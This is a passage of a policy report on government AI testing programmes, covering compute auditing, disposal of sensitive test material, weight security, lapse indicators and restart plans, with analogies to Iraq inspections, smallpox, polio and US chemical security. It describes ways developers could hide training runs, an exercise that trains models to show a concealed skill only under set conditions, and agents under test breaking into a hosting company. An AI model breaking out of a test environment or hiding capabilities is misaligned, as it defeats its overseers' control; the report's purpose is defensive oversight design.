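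The earlier inspections kept much of their effect during the four years when inspectors were absent from Iraq. The UN commission had overseen the destruction of about 690 tonnes of chemical agents, along with munitions, equipment and a large biological weapons plant. Iraq could not quickly replace these, especially under sanctions. The sanctions and the fear of discovery also discouraged it from rebuilding, so the inspections were only partly responsible. The inspectors' absence made outsiders much less certain about Iraq's weapons, but it did not make Iraq much more dangerous.

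### Copied software and records of computing use

A gap in AI inspections could be more dangerous than a gap in chemical weapons inspections, because software is much easier to move and replace than a chemical plant. Destroying a plant sets a weapons programme back by years. If a developer deletes a model's weights in front of an inspector, another copy can remain on a different machine with no chemical trace to reveal it, so the inspector cannot prove that every copy is gone.

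Training a leading model is harder to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Belfield would give data-centre auditors anonymised reports of chip use to help enforce the rule that developers give notice of large training runs. In one version, the auditor sends coded questions to random chips, and a chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work, and inspectors could later compare the reports with the machines on site.

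Records of chip use could show whether a company had the capacity for an undeclared training run. For example, a run of 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold for extra scrutiny, would take about 2.9 million chip-days on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. If a company with that many chips could account for only 80% of their time, the other 20% would be enough for a run of this size in about five months. An auditor would not know whether the run had happened, but could ask the company to explain the unaccounted time.

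The comparison works best for large training runs at known sites. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing and could go unnoticed among ordinary jobs. A company could also spread a run across several data centres or rent chips abroad. Belfield accepts that his scheme would be less useful if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for large concentrations of chips. Copying a finished model uses almost no computing, so these records are much more useful for detecting new training than for finding existing weights.

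Belfield's 2024 scheme would need a new legal basis in the United States because it built on reporting duties under President Biden's AI order, which is no longer in force. Until a government restores such duties, a small unit could ask developers for quarterly totals of chip time and a list of their largest runs, and have an auditor compare these with electricity bills and cloud invoices. Developers may regard the figures as commercially sensitive, but the auditor could keep them confidential and report only whether they matched the bills and invoices.

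Employees can reveal a hidden project that leaves no clear trace in these records. SB 53 protects some staff who report catastrophic risks, mainly those whose jobs involve managing safety incidents, so an engineer on another team may have less protection. Insiders' reports can also be false, and Iraq's defectors included a fabricator as well as a valuable source. A testing unit should therefore treat an employee's report as a reason to inspect rather than as proof. Inspection is possible only if someone still has the right to enter the building or obtain the model.

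## Storing or destroying sensitive material

Testing programmes hold some of the material they ask developers to protect, including models without safeguards and correct answers to hazardous questions. When a programme closes, its staff leave and its funding ends, but the files stay on its machines until someone moves or deletes them. Managers need to decide what to do with each item before the staff who can locate it leave.

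### What a closing programme holds

A manager can destroy an item, keep it, publish it, or consolidate it by reducing many copies to one or two under a single custodian. The choice depends on how much harm a leak would do, whether anyone will need the item again, and whether someone else already has a safer copy.

Model weights from a developer are usually the simplest case. The developer has the original, so the programme loses little by deleting its copy, provided the developer agrees to keep the same version. Weights that the testers have modified need more thought, because they may exist nowhere else. Testers sometimes train an open-weight model to remove its refusals or bring out a hidden skill. They should delete the modified version unless investigators need it. Deleting the original open-weight model would protect no one, because anyone can download it.

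Hazardous questions and answers are expensive to write, and a successor could use them immediately, so it usually makes sense to gather them in one place. If a test can no longer distinguish between strong models but still contains dangerous answers, the custodian should destroy it rather than keep it. Secrecy offers less protection once freely available models can answer most of the questions, but expert-checked answers are still more useful to an attacker than a model that is sometimes wrong.

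The main results of uplift studies should be public, because other governments and researchers need to know how much a model helped. The detailed records are more sensitive, since they may show which advice got a novice past a difficult step.

The programme should report undisclosed software vulnerabilities to the software's maker rather than archive them. While it keeps a vulnerability secret, every user of the software remains exposed, and somebody else may find the same flaw. Once the programme has confirmed that a fix exists, it should delete any working attack code.

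The table gives the usual choice for each kind of material. These choices are judgements, and public-records law may require a government body to keep some items longer.

| Material | Usual choice | Custodian | Who may have access | First review | Evidence of disposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights supplied by a developer | Delete the programme's copy once the developer confirms it has the same version | The developer | Named testers, with the developer's consent | 12 months | A wiping record for each machine and the developer's signed receipt |
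| Weights changed by the testers | Delete, unless an investigation needs them | Receiving body's secure site | Two named officials acting together | 6 months | A wiping record that an outsider has checked |
| Hazardous questions and answers | Consolidate into two copies | Receiving body | Testers who need them, on machines without internet access | 6 months | A list of the destroyed copies |
| Uplift results | Publish a summary and keep the details | Receiving body | Approved researchers, case by case | 2 years | A list of what was removed before publication |
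| Undisclosed vulnerabilities | Report, then delete | National cyber defence agency | The agency and the software's maker | 90 days | The maker's confirmation and a deletion record |
| Test logs | Keep those behind major results and incidents | Receiving body | Successor testers and investigators | 12 months | A list of deleted logs by model and date |
| Contracts | Keep | Receiving body's legal office | Lawyers and auditors | When the confidentiality duties end | The archive's disposal record |
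| Passwords and access keys | Cancel at once | Receiving body's security officer, for the list of cancellations | Nobody | One week | A failed attempt to log in with each one |

### Smallpox in two authorised laboratories and a forgotten box

Only two laboratories are internationally authorised to keep variola, the virus that causes smallpox. One belongs to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the other is VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk. In 2007 the World Health Assembly told WHO to inspect both every two years and to publish the reports with sensitive details removed. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* explains that independent experts usually visit after a laboratory has shut down for annual maintenance and decontamination, because they can then enter areas that are hard to reach while staff are handling live virus.

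The inspectors advise but do not take over responsibility. After the 2017 visit to Atlanta, WHO (2017) stated that safe storage remained the CDC's job and asked for a plan within 30 days to address the points raised. The most recent Atlanta inspection ended on 1 May 2026. WHO (2026) reports that the inspectors found nothing that needed immediate correction but again asked for an action plan.

The inspections have often been late. VECTOR had none between February 2019 and October 2023, and Atlanta has had three gaps of about three years each. The COVID-19 pandemic probably explains the delays that began in 2019, but two of the Atlanta gaps came earlier. Outsiders can see these delays because WHO publishes the date of every visit. A custodian of sensitive AI material could also publish its inspection dates without revealing anything about what it stores.

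Even punctual inspections of the two authorised laboratories would not have found the smallpox virus discovered near Washington in 2014. On 1 July, FDA staff clearing out laboratories on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus before a move found 327 unclaimed vials in a cold room, six of them labelled "variola" (FDA, 2016). Later tests confirmed that the six contained smallpox virus (Bernard, *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel*).

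The vials were in 12 boxes in the corner of a cold store that staff seldom used. FDA officials thought someone had put them there between 1946 and 1964, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smallpox find was among hundreds of other long-lost vials, FDA says* (2014). The vials containing infectious agents were sealed and intact, and the FDA found no evidence that anyone had been exposed. The laboratory had moved from NIH to the FDA in 1972, according to Infection Control Today. The vials stayed in the cold store through that move and the eradication of smallpox.

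An NIH-appointed review panel, quoted in The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems*, found that neither agency had made any one person fully responsible for the room and its contents. Individual scientists could be responsible for their own samples, but nobody had to account for a box without an owner. A shared drive at an AI testing body can have the same problem, especially after the team has changed departments. The custodian therefore needs to be responsible for whole storage areas, including files that nobody claims.

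### Polio certificates, inventories and leaks

Poliovirus is in far more places than smallpox virus, because vaccine makers and diagnostic laboratories still use it. Countries survey their laboratories every year and keep a national inventory of those that hold the virus. A laboratory that has no essential need for its stocks must destroy them or transfer them to one that does.

Each facility that keeps poliovirus needs a certificate of containment and must pass a full audit every three years to keep that certificate. A national authority oversees the facility. If the facility does not comply, the authority should tell it to stop work and, if necessary, give up its stocks. Setting up this system takes time. *Implementation of Poliovirus Containment in Poliovirus Designated Facilities* (Ottendorfer, Vander Kelen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States created its authority, inventory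 and list of approved facilities between 2017 and 2024.

The inventory also has to cover material that people do not think of as containing poliovirus. A laboratory studying another disease may have old stool or sewage samples that contain the virus, so GPEI gives such laboratories separate rules for potentially infectious material. GPEI also notes that countries cannot finish identifying this material until all use of live vaccine has stopped, because new samples keep arriving. AI programmes have a similar problem with test logs, draft questions and email attachments.

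Certified facilities can still leak. In 2014 a vaccine plant in Belgium accidentally released 45 litres of concentrate into the sewers. It contained 10¹³ infectious particles of wild type 3 poliovirus, some of which reached rivers and the North Sea. For several days the concentration was high enough to infect people who swam in the water or ate raw shellfish.

Detection is much harder when nobody notices an accident. *Response to a wild poliovirus type 2 (WPV2)-shedding event following accidental exposure* (Duizer, Ruijs and colleagues, 2017) describes a spill at a Dutch vaccine plant in April 2017. Staff knew at once that two workers might have been exposed, and tests found poliovirus in one of them four days later. The worker isolated at home until the virus had cleared, and nobody else caught it.

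The first sign of the 2022 Dutch case came from a programme that had tested sewage around every Dutch polio facility since 2020; no one had reported a spill. *Wild poliovirus type 3 (WPV3)-shedding event following detection in environmental surveillance* (Duizer, Ruijs and colleagues, 2023) reports that the laboratory analysed 74 samples in 2022 and found live virus in one, taken on 15 November. Small genetic changes suggested that the virus had been growing in a person and had not come straight from the plant's stocks. Health officials screened all 51 employees with access to the strain and on 8 December identified one who was infected.

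The employee was fully vaccinated and had no symptoms. Because vaccination rates were too low where the employee lived, the plant provided a house elsewhere for a 33-day isolation. All 27 contacts tested negative. Without the sewage tests, the infection would probably have gone unnoticed. The closest equivalent for a secret AI test is to search public datasets regularly for the test's questions and check whether new models have memorised the answers.

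Being able to trace a leak also helps. Vaccine makers use known strains of poliovirus, so genetic analysis can show that a case came from a laboratory or factory. Between 2000 and 2003, doctors in India found such a strain in nine children with sudden paralysis, and investigators later found it in a single batch of oral vaccine. The method is less useful when several places hold the same strain. *Facility-Associated Release of Polioviruses into Communities* lists a 1991 case in France in which investigators could not confirm the source. An AI custodian can do better by giving each holder a slightly different copy of a test.

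GPEI expects containment to cost US$2 million to US$4 million a year throughout its ten-year strategy, even as its total spending falls by about half. This probably excludes much of what the facilities spend on their own buildings and guards. Containment spending does not fall too because the stocks remain dangerous after the outbreaks stop, and GPEI expects containment to become more important as immunity wanes. A closing AI programme should likewise give its custodian a fixed annual sum for storage, separate from the testing budget.

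### The sealed archive of the Iraq inspectors

The UN inspectors in Iraq had to decide what to do with their records when the Security Council closed their commission, UNMOVIC, in June 2007. The archive contained paper documents, videotapes, photographs, CDs, equipment and chemical agents, according to Security Council Report's *Iraq (UNMOVIC)* (2007). Fourteen employees remained in July to sort it. The commission's spokesman told Arms Control Today that most of the documents were "sprinkled in some way" with information that could help someone make weapons. The staff therefore could not lock away a few dangerous files and open the rest.

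The commission had nevertheless published a long account of Iraq's weapons programmes. It told the UN Security Council that it had removed technical details that could help someone build weapons or their delivery systems, as well as confidential names of companies, banks, countries and individuals. An AI programme could likewise publish its uplift results without the advice that helped participants or the commercial details of the model.

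The rest of the archive came under long restrictions. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 21 November 2007 from the President of the Security Council* (2007) proposed closing "confidential" information for 30 years and "strictly confidential" information for 60. If those periods run from 2007, they end in 2037 and 2067. The Secretary-General would then review the material every five years and consult any state that had supplied it in confidence, and could recommend to the Council that it be released.

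Governments and bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency could ask for earlier access. A committee of three would consider each request and send its recommendation to the Council, which could object. The Council also wanted monthly updates on the closure and a briefing on better physical security for the archive. The commission had set aside $12 million for archiving, disposing of property and paying outstanding bills. The United Nations (2009) issued its detailed rules for the archive two years after the commission closed.

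Two features of these terms would suit an AI programme. Whoever supplied the material has a say in its release, which should make developers more willing to share it, and investigators have a way to see the material before the period ends. The periods should vary more than they did for Iraq, because instructions for connecting a 2026 model to its tools will be useless within a few years, but advice on growing a pathogen could remain dangerous for decades.

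The archive contained only what the inspectors had collected. According to Scoop, the head of the commission said he could not guarantee that all the "cookbooks" describing how to make the weapons were secure or destroyed. The inspectors also did not know where 7,900 pieces of dual-use equipment had gone.

### Copies that nobody can count

Smallpox and polio stocks are physical, and making another stock requires growing more virus. Copying a computer file leaves the original unchanged, so the owner may never learn of a theft. If a programme has 20 copies of a file and a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of finding them all is only 36% (0.95²⁰).

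The difference is smaller than it seems because scientists can now build some viruses from published genetic sequences, so destroying every vial would not remove the danger for good. GPEI notes that the long argument over whether to destroy the last smallpox stocks has changed along with this technology. The 2014 vials also show that nobody could prove all the old stocks were gone. Copying weights is still easier than making a virus, since it takes only storage space rather than a laboratory and skill, though few people could run the largest models.

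The public has no protection similar to vaccination once model weights leak. Facilities that hold poliovirus are supposed to operate where at least 90% of infants have been vaccinated, so that an escaped virus can infect few people. Network owners can fix known software flaws before a model is stolen, but they cannot prepare for attacks that no one has discovered yet. Custodians also cannot recall weights that a developer has published.

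A deletion certificate can show who deleted the known copies and when, and who would be responsible if another copy appeared, but it cannot prove that every copy is gone. Iraq lacked adequate records of this kind for the weapons it destroyed in 1991.

### The disposal procedure

First, the manager forbids new copies, blocks transfers to portable drives and, after confirming that one protected backup exists, stops automatic backups of sensitive folders. Otherwise the inventory will be out of date before anyone finishes it. Staff should also pause routine deletion, because it may destroy evidence or the only good copy.

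The team then makes the inventory. Each entry needs to describe the item and list its owner, its location, the people with access and any contract that restricts what the programme may do with it. It should also include the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the contents. Changing even one character in the file produces a different hash, so staff can later confirm they have the right version without reading it.

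Some copies will be outside the programme. The team should search contracts, email records and download logs for contractors, reviewers, partner laboratories and former staff who may have material. It should ask each in writing what they hold and require a signed answer. An amnesty for honest mistakes would help, since a former employee who kept a file improperly may otherwise stay silent.

The team normally revokes access next. Doing it earlier could lock out people who are helping to find the copies, but the team should cancel an account immediately if its owner has left or there is any sign of theft. Shared passwords and the keys that let one program connect to another are easy to overlook.

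The team can now transfer or delete each item. For a transfer, the receiving body hashes the file it received and checks the result against the inventory before the sender deletes anything. Ordinary delete commands often leave the data on the disk, so staff should overwrite the disk, destroy it physically or, if the data was always encrypted, destroy every copy of the encryption key. The last method is quick, but it fails if anyone ever saved an unencrypted copy. Backups may take months to expire, so the record should give the date the last one will be gone.

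An outsider should then check the work, preferably someone from an audit office with the necessary clearance. Checking every item may be too slow, but a random sample can reveal careless work. If 5% of a large inventory was handled wrongly, a random sample of 59 items has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. The outsider should also search a few storage areas for unlisted items, which a sample drawn from the inventory would miss.

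The custodian schedules reviews of the sensitive material. Each review should end in a decision to keep, move, publish or destroy the item, and it should be kept only if someone gives a current reason. The review dates should be in an office calendar because an individual employee may leave.

A programme that closes within days cannot do all of these steps in order. It should encrypt everything, hand the material and the keys to separate officials at the receiving body, and cancel outside access. The inventory can wait, as long as the receiving body hires someone who knew the old system.

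### A secret biology test from start to finish

Suppose a closing programme has a secret test of 300 biology questions with answers. Replacing it would cost $450,000 at the price assumed earlier, and a new one might take as long to build as DualChem did. The best models score about 60%, so the test is still informative. The receiving body wants to use it, and the testers have eight weeks before their jobs end.

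On the first day, the director stops all copying of the test. Over the next three weeks, two people look for copies independently. One finds 18 by interviewing staff and reading contracts. The other finds 20 by scanning the programme's machines and email for distinctive phrases. Fifteen copies appear on both lists, so together they have found 23 different copies.

Ecologists use a simple formula to estimate the size of an animal population from two such searches, and it works here too. If the searches find n₁ and n₂ copies, with m in common, the estimated total is:

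n₁ × n₂ / m

The estimate is 18 × 20 / 15, or 24, so there is probably about one more copy. The team looks again and finds an early draft in an outside reviewer's personal email. The estimate assumes that the two searches were independent and that every copy was equally easy to find, so it isn't useful for copies that someone has deliberately hidden.

Keeping fewer copies makes a leak much less likely. If each copy has a 2% chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 38% with 24 copies and 4% with two. The team therefore transfers one encrypted copy to the receiving body and stores another in a different secure building in case of fire. It checks both against the hash in the inventory and deletes the other 24 in week five.

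The head of biology testing at the receiving body becomes the custodian. Opening the test requires two people, and staff run it only on machines without internet access, unless a developer's model can only be reached online. Before sharing the test with an ally, the custodian rewords ten questions, using one of two wordings for each. This gives 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible versions, so each ally can receive a different one and a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient.

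Developers may also have logged some of the questions, because the programme sent questions to their servers whenever it tested a closed model remotely. The team asks each of the five developers to delete any such logs and to confirm that it has not used them in training. The team cannot verify the answers directly, so it records them in the file as unverified. An outside auditor checks the rest of the disposal in week six.

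Six months later, the custodian writes 100 new questions of similar difficulty and gives both sets to the latest model, which scores 75% on the old questions and 55% on the new ones. The margin of error on the difference is about 11 points, so a 20-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A leak is now a serious possibility, although the new questions may be harder than intended. The custodian stops relying on the old test for new models and investigates. If two later reviews find no further use for the old test, two officials destroy both copies and sign a record of the hash, date and method that includes none of the questions.

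### Security for model weights

Model weights need stronger protection than most government files, because a thief could use a stolen model without the developer's restrictions. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) describes 38 ways to attack weights and defines five levels of security. The first level should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal groups and many dishonest insiders, and the fifth is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND recommends keeping all copies in a small number of tightly controlled systems, which is another reason for a closing programme to give up its copies.

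One common defence is to limit how fast data can leave the secure system. A large model might take up a terabyte, or a million megabytes. At one megabyte per second, copying it out would take more than 11 days, which gives staff time to notice. Anthropic included limits of this kind among the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, though it did not claim that those protections would stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Such a limit doesn't protect a test set, because three hundred questions and answers take up about a megabyte and could be copied out in a second. Protecting tests therefore depends more on controlling who can open them.

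Custodians also have to consider attacks by AI systems. In July 2026, for example, agents under test broke into a model-hosting company. Stored weights and test answers should therefore be on machines that no agent under test can reach, even indirectly through a shared password or software server.

A small receiving body may be unable to protect weights as well as the developer does. It can instead keep only a hash of the weights and a right to test the model on the developer's machines. This lowers the risk of theft but makes the government dependent on the developer's cooperation. If cooperation is already poor, the government may have reason to keep a copy of the weights in a secure building run by the intelligence agencies, provided its contract allows this.

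### Keeping models for later investigators

Deleting weights can also destroy evidence. If someone discovers in 2028 that a model helped with an attack in 2026, investigators will want to test the exact version involved, because a newer model may behave differently and old test scores cover only what testers thought to measure. American guidance already advises organisations to preserve a model's weights after an incident, but that does not help if the developer deleted them before anyone noticed the incident.

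Some developers plan to keep their retired models. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models and the models' own possible interests. The promise helps investigators, but it may not cover versions whose safeguards were removed for testing, and it does not give governments the right to examine the preserved weights.

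A contract could fill some of these gaps by requiring the developer to keep each tested version, including any without safeguards, for a fixed period after its last use. The receiving body would hold a hash of each version, so that investigators who later needed the model could check that the developer had produced the right file. A hash cannot be used to recover a lost file, so the contract should also require the developer to load each stored version once a year and confirm that it still runs.

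A longer storage period covers incidents that come to light later, but it also gives thieves more time. Some of the agent incidents of 2026 took up to about four months to come to light, so twelve months would be more than enough for delays of that length. It would not cover a biological plot that took years to prepare. A longer period in offline storage is easier to justify for the few models that testers judged most dangerous.

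While an investigation is open, nobody should delete anything relevant to it, including logs and staff messages. The investigator, not the developer or the closing programme, should decide when this hold ends, and should have to renew it every six months. Without the renewal requirement, a temporary hold could keep a dangerous model in storage long after the people who requested the hold have moved to other work.

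## Noticing that monitoring has lapsed and restarting it

When testers report fewer dangerous capabilities than they did a year ago, the models may have become safer. The testers may also have examined fewer models, or examined them less well. The expected number of findings in a period is:

N × t × d × s

The number of dangerous models a programme finds depends on the number of major releases, the share it examines, the share that have a dangerous capability, and the sensitivity of its tests. Only the share with a dangerous capability measures the danger. If a programme examines 90% of 20 releases, half of the releases are dangerous, and its tests detect 60% of the dangerous models examined, it should find about five. If a year later 70% of 20 releases are dangerous, but the programme examines only 40% of them and its tests detect only 40% of the dangerous models examined, it should find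 about two. A minister who counts findings would think the danger had more than halved, although the share of dangerous releases had risen from 50% to 70%.

Polio officials have the same problem, so they track how well their surveillance is working as well as the virus itself. Besides the expected rate of non-polio paralysis, the Polio Transition Independent Monitoring Board looks at the share of samples that get a laboratory result within 35 days.

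### Six indicators and a scorecard

For AI, the most direct indicator is the share of major releases that the body tested before launch. An outsider should keep the list of releases, because a body that falls behind could otherwise shorten it. The median time from release to result shows how quickly findings reach the officials who would act on them. Releases without a result must count as the slowest cases, or the median would improve whenever the testers gave up on a difficult model.

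Four indicators can show that monitoring has lapsed: the age of the newest test in each field, the number of vacant specialist posts, the number of expired access agreements with developers, and the time since the last public or parliamentary report. A test's age should run from the day its builders finished it, since a unit can rerun an old test every week and learn little. Posts should also count as vacant when their holders are on long leave or on loan to other offices. A body that publishes on only some models needs a separate count for the rest, as the American centre would since the June restriction.

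The scorecard below is for an invented country, Norvia, at the end of each quarter. The alarm levels are judgements.

| | Alarm level | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | None | $40m | $40m | $40m | $40m |
| Authorised posts | None | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Models found to be dangerous | None | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Major releases with a result | None | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
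| Releases tested before launch | Below 50% | 80% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Median time from release to result | Over 30 days | 8 days | 19 days | 47 days | No result for most |
| Age of newest cyber test | Over 9 months | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| Age of newest biology test | Over 18 months | 14 months | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months |
| Age of newest chemistry test | Over 18 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 15 months |
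| Vacant specialist posts | Over 25% | 2 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Expired access agreements | 1 or more | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Time since last report | Over 6 months | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months | 10 months |

Norvia's testing body finds fewer dangerous models each quarter only because it has fewer results. In every quarter, half the models with a result were dangerous. The true share may be higher if the expired agreements covered the most advanced models. The top three rows can still look reassuring, because they show only that the body has kept its budget and posts and is finding fewer dangerous models.

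No indicator passed its alarm level in the second quarter, although vacancies had tripled. By the third quarter, five of the eight indicators had passed theirs. Officials should therefore watch trends in the indicators as well as the alarms.

Something similar happened to Integrated Disease Surveillance and Response, a disease reporting system that 46 of the 47 countries in WHO's African region have adopted. According to the Polio Transition Independent Monitoring Board, it worked well in its first decade, when the United States paid for much of it. Its performance fell markedly after that funding ended. The countries still owned the system in theory, but some disease programmes built their own reporting systems alongside it.

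### Testing the testers with a planted capability

A body could score well on all six indicators even if it tested every model badly. To measure sensitivity, someone has to give the testers a model with a known dangerous skill and see whether they find that skill.

An outside team could take an open-weight model, make ten copies and train five of them in a skill that resembles a dangerous one but is of no use to an attacker, such as breaking into an invented type of software that runs only on the exercise network. The team would train each of the five to show the skill only under certain conditions, such as when it has a particular tool, so that the testers have to draw it out. It would train the other five on harmless material, so that the testers cannot identify the planted models by checking which files have changed.

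The team then submits all ten under made-up names, with the usual deadlines. The testers know that such exercises happen but not when. To imitate a closed model, the team needs a developer willing to host the planted version. The exercise measures how many of the five the testers find, how long they take, how often they wrongly flag a harmless copy, and whether their warning reaches the official who would have to act.

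Five planted models are too few to estimate a unit's sensitivity precisely. A good unit, with a sensitivity of 0.9, would miss at least one model 41% of the time and two or more 8% of the time. A unit with a sensitivity of 0.6 would miss two or more 66% of the time. If a unit finds all five, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its sensitivity is at least 0.55.

After one miss, the testers should have two weeks to find out whether the prompts, the tools or a lack of time caused it. They should then repeat the corrected test on the leading models they recently cleared. After two misses, the director should tell the minister that recent clean results in that field are unreliable. An ally or an outside evaluator should also test the next major releases until the unit passes a new exercise. The minister should not cut the unit's budget in response, because that would make the problem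 worse and give staff a reason to avoid exercises.

Passing does not guarantee that the unit would find a capability that emerged in ordinary training, which may be easier or harder to draw out than one trained into a model on purpose. The outside team should therefore change the skill and the hiding method each time.

### The chemical programme that expired in 2023

The US Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing or releasing dangerous chemicals. High-risk sites had to write security plans, accept inspections and have staff checked against the government's terrorist watchlist.

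For years the programme had money and a mandate but did little monitoring. The Washington Times (2012) reported that after four and a half years and nearly half a billion dollars, it had not approved any of the more than 4,000 security plans that sites had submitted. Its software had also miscalculated the risks at some plants in 2009 and 2010, and nobody told senior managers until 2011. In 2014 Republican staff on a Senate committee found that the government had failed to inspect virtually all the sites it considered at higher risk, according to Insurance Journal (2014).

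By 2023 the programme had improved and was carrying out about 160 inspections a month, enough to visit each of its 3,200 high-risk sites every 20 months. Its legal authority expired at the end of July. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote before the summer recess. Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023) predicted that Congress would probably renew the programme by September.

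Inspections stopped at once. Four months later, Murray (2023), who led the programme at CISA, reported in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that more than a third of inspections had been finding security gaps. Murray estimated that at least 200 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals in those four months. CISA no longer had an accurate national picture of where such chemicals were.

The personnel checks stopped too. CISA had been vetting about 9,000 names a month, so sites had to decide whether to give roughly 36,000 people access without that vetting. CISA also closed the online portal and could no longer confirm that existing credentials were valid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*.

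Murray, who was campaigning for renewal, thought the checks would probably have identified a known or suspected terrorist during those four months. The record puts the chance closer to even. The department later counted 13 matches among about 500,000 people. At that rate, 36,000 names would produce at least one match about 61% of the time. If the 13 matches were instead spread evenly over the seven and a half years of vetting, the chance of at least one in four months would be about 43%. A match also does not prove that someone planned an attack.

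Paul predicted that "nobody will notice" the lapse. In Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*, he argued that companies had had 20 years to strengthen their sites and would not tear down their fences. He was probably right that the fences would stay, but a company cannot check the terrorist watchlist itself, and a site that acquired dangerous chemicals after the lapse may never have had to strengthen its security.

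The chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee had asked for a study of what would happen if the programme ended. When it lapsed, he said, "I guess we'll find out this way." Three years later, the Government Accountability Office's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) found that CISA had never assessed the effects of the lapse. CISA also no longer kept the old inspection data in a form the auditors could use, so the lapse had removed much of the evidence needed to judge its effects.

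Congress has not restored the authority. GAO described the programme as discontinued, and CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reports that it has not come back. GAO recommended voluntary watchlist checks, which had cost about $500,000 a year under the old programme. The department refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems, and asked GAO to treat the recommendation as already carried out.

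CISA still offers voluntary help to chemical sites, but with far fewer people. Between September 2024 and September 2025, its authorised posts for chemical security fell by 8%, from 224 to 207, while the number of staff at work fell by 76%, from 214 to 52. Checking only the authorised posts would have missed almost all of the decline.

This also made a restart much harder. In the first days of the lapse, about 100 inspectors were still employed and working on the voluntary scheme, so a renewal in September 2023 could have quickly returned them to their old work. By 2026 many experienced people had left, and companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call. An AI programme would have even less time to restart, because fences and cameras keep working without inspectors, while test results from last year's models provide little information about this year's.

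### A restart plan

Staff should write the restart plan while the programme is still working, because the people who know how to write it may leave early in a lapse. Signs of greater danger, such as an open-weight model that matches a dangerous closed one, should trigger a restart. So should signs of a lapse: three scorecard alarms in one quarter, two misses in a planted-capability exercise, or the loss of legal authority. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative has left such planning late. It lists complacency among the risks after eradication and calls for criteria for correcting course, but it has yet to define the triggers for its own transition.

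Officials may also disagree about whether a trigger has been met. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) warns that such disputes can block action, and argues that a state must know beforehand who will act and with what authority and resources. One named official could be required to restart testing once an auditor confirms that the trigger has been met. The minister could stop the restart within five working days, but only by giving parliament written reasons. If nobody acted, testing would resume. The chemical programme had the opposite default and ended because Congress did not act in time.

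An expiry date makes legislators review a programme, and Paul used this one to press for a separate bill against duplicate federal programmes. A law could keep that review by extending the authority for a year at a time unless legislators vote to end it.

| Time after the trigger | Action | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Release the reserve and call the people on the recall list | Named official |
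| Day 3 | Ask developers to renew access | Developer contacts |
| Day 14 | Finish standard tests on the leading open-weight models | Head of the residual unit |
| Day 30 | Finish standard tests on the leading closed models | Head of the residual unit |
| Day 90 | Start building any overdue tests and run a planted-capability exercise | Unit director and outside team |

The reserve should be in an account that the named official can draw on without a new vote. Under the illustrative budgets for a residual unit, bringing the ten-person version up to full strength for six months would cost about $2.5 million. Recalled specialists may charge more than permanent staff, so a $4 million reserve would be safer.

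The recall list needs more names than the unit has places. If each former tester has a 50% chance of being free within two weeks, the unit needs 17 names for a 93% chance of getting six people. This assumes their availability is independent, but an AI company that employs several of them might refuse to release any. The list should record each person's employer, conflicts of interest and security clearance expiry date, and someone should call everyone on it twice a year.

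The 30-day target is based on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones, which takes four to seven months in cyber capabilities. A quarterly scorecard can take three months to reveal a lapse, so if the restart took another three, the gap in monitoring would last six months. A 30-day restart would shorten the gap to about four months.

### General capacity or plans for named scenarios

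A government could prepare for particular emergencies, such as the theft of a model that can attack power grids, or build staff, powers and contacts that would help in many emergencies. Mengesha and colleagues favour the second approach. They point out that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people who spread COVID-19 without symptoms. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, so plans based only on it could miss new AI dangers.

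Researchers tested a method for choosing which government capabilities to build. They collected scenarios that were as different as possible, covering AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power, then rated whether each capability would help in each scenario. Getting institutions to act and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every ranking method.

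The exception was a strict rule that counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32%. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and at most two people rated each one, so the ranking could easily change. Still, broad coordination plausibly helps in most crises, even though it can stop only a few.

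General capacity is also politically easy to cut because no particular danger seems to depend on it. A restart plan should therefore put most of its money into people, computing and access, and add a few short plans for powers that take a long time to arrange, such as the power to order the shutdown of a stolen model running on rented computers. Rehearsing named scenarios can also show whether the general capacity would work.

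### Recurring reports on smallpox

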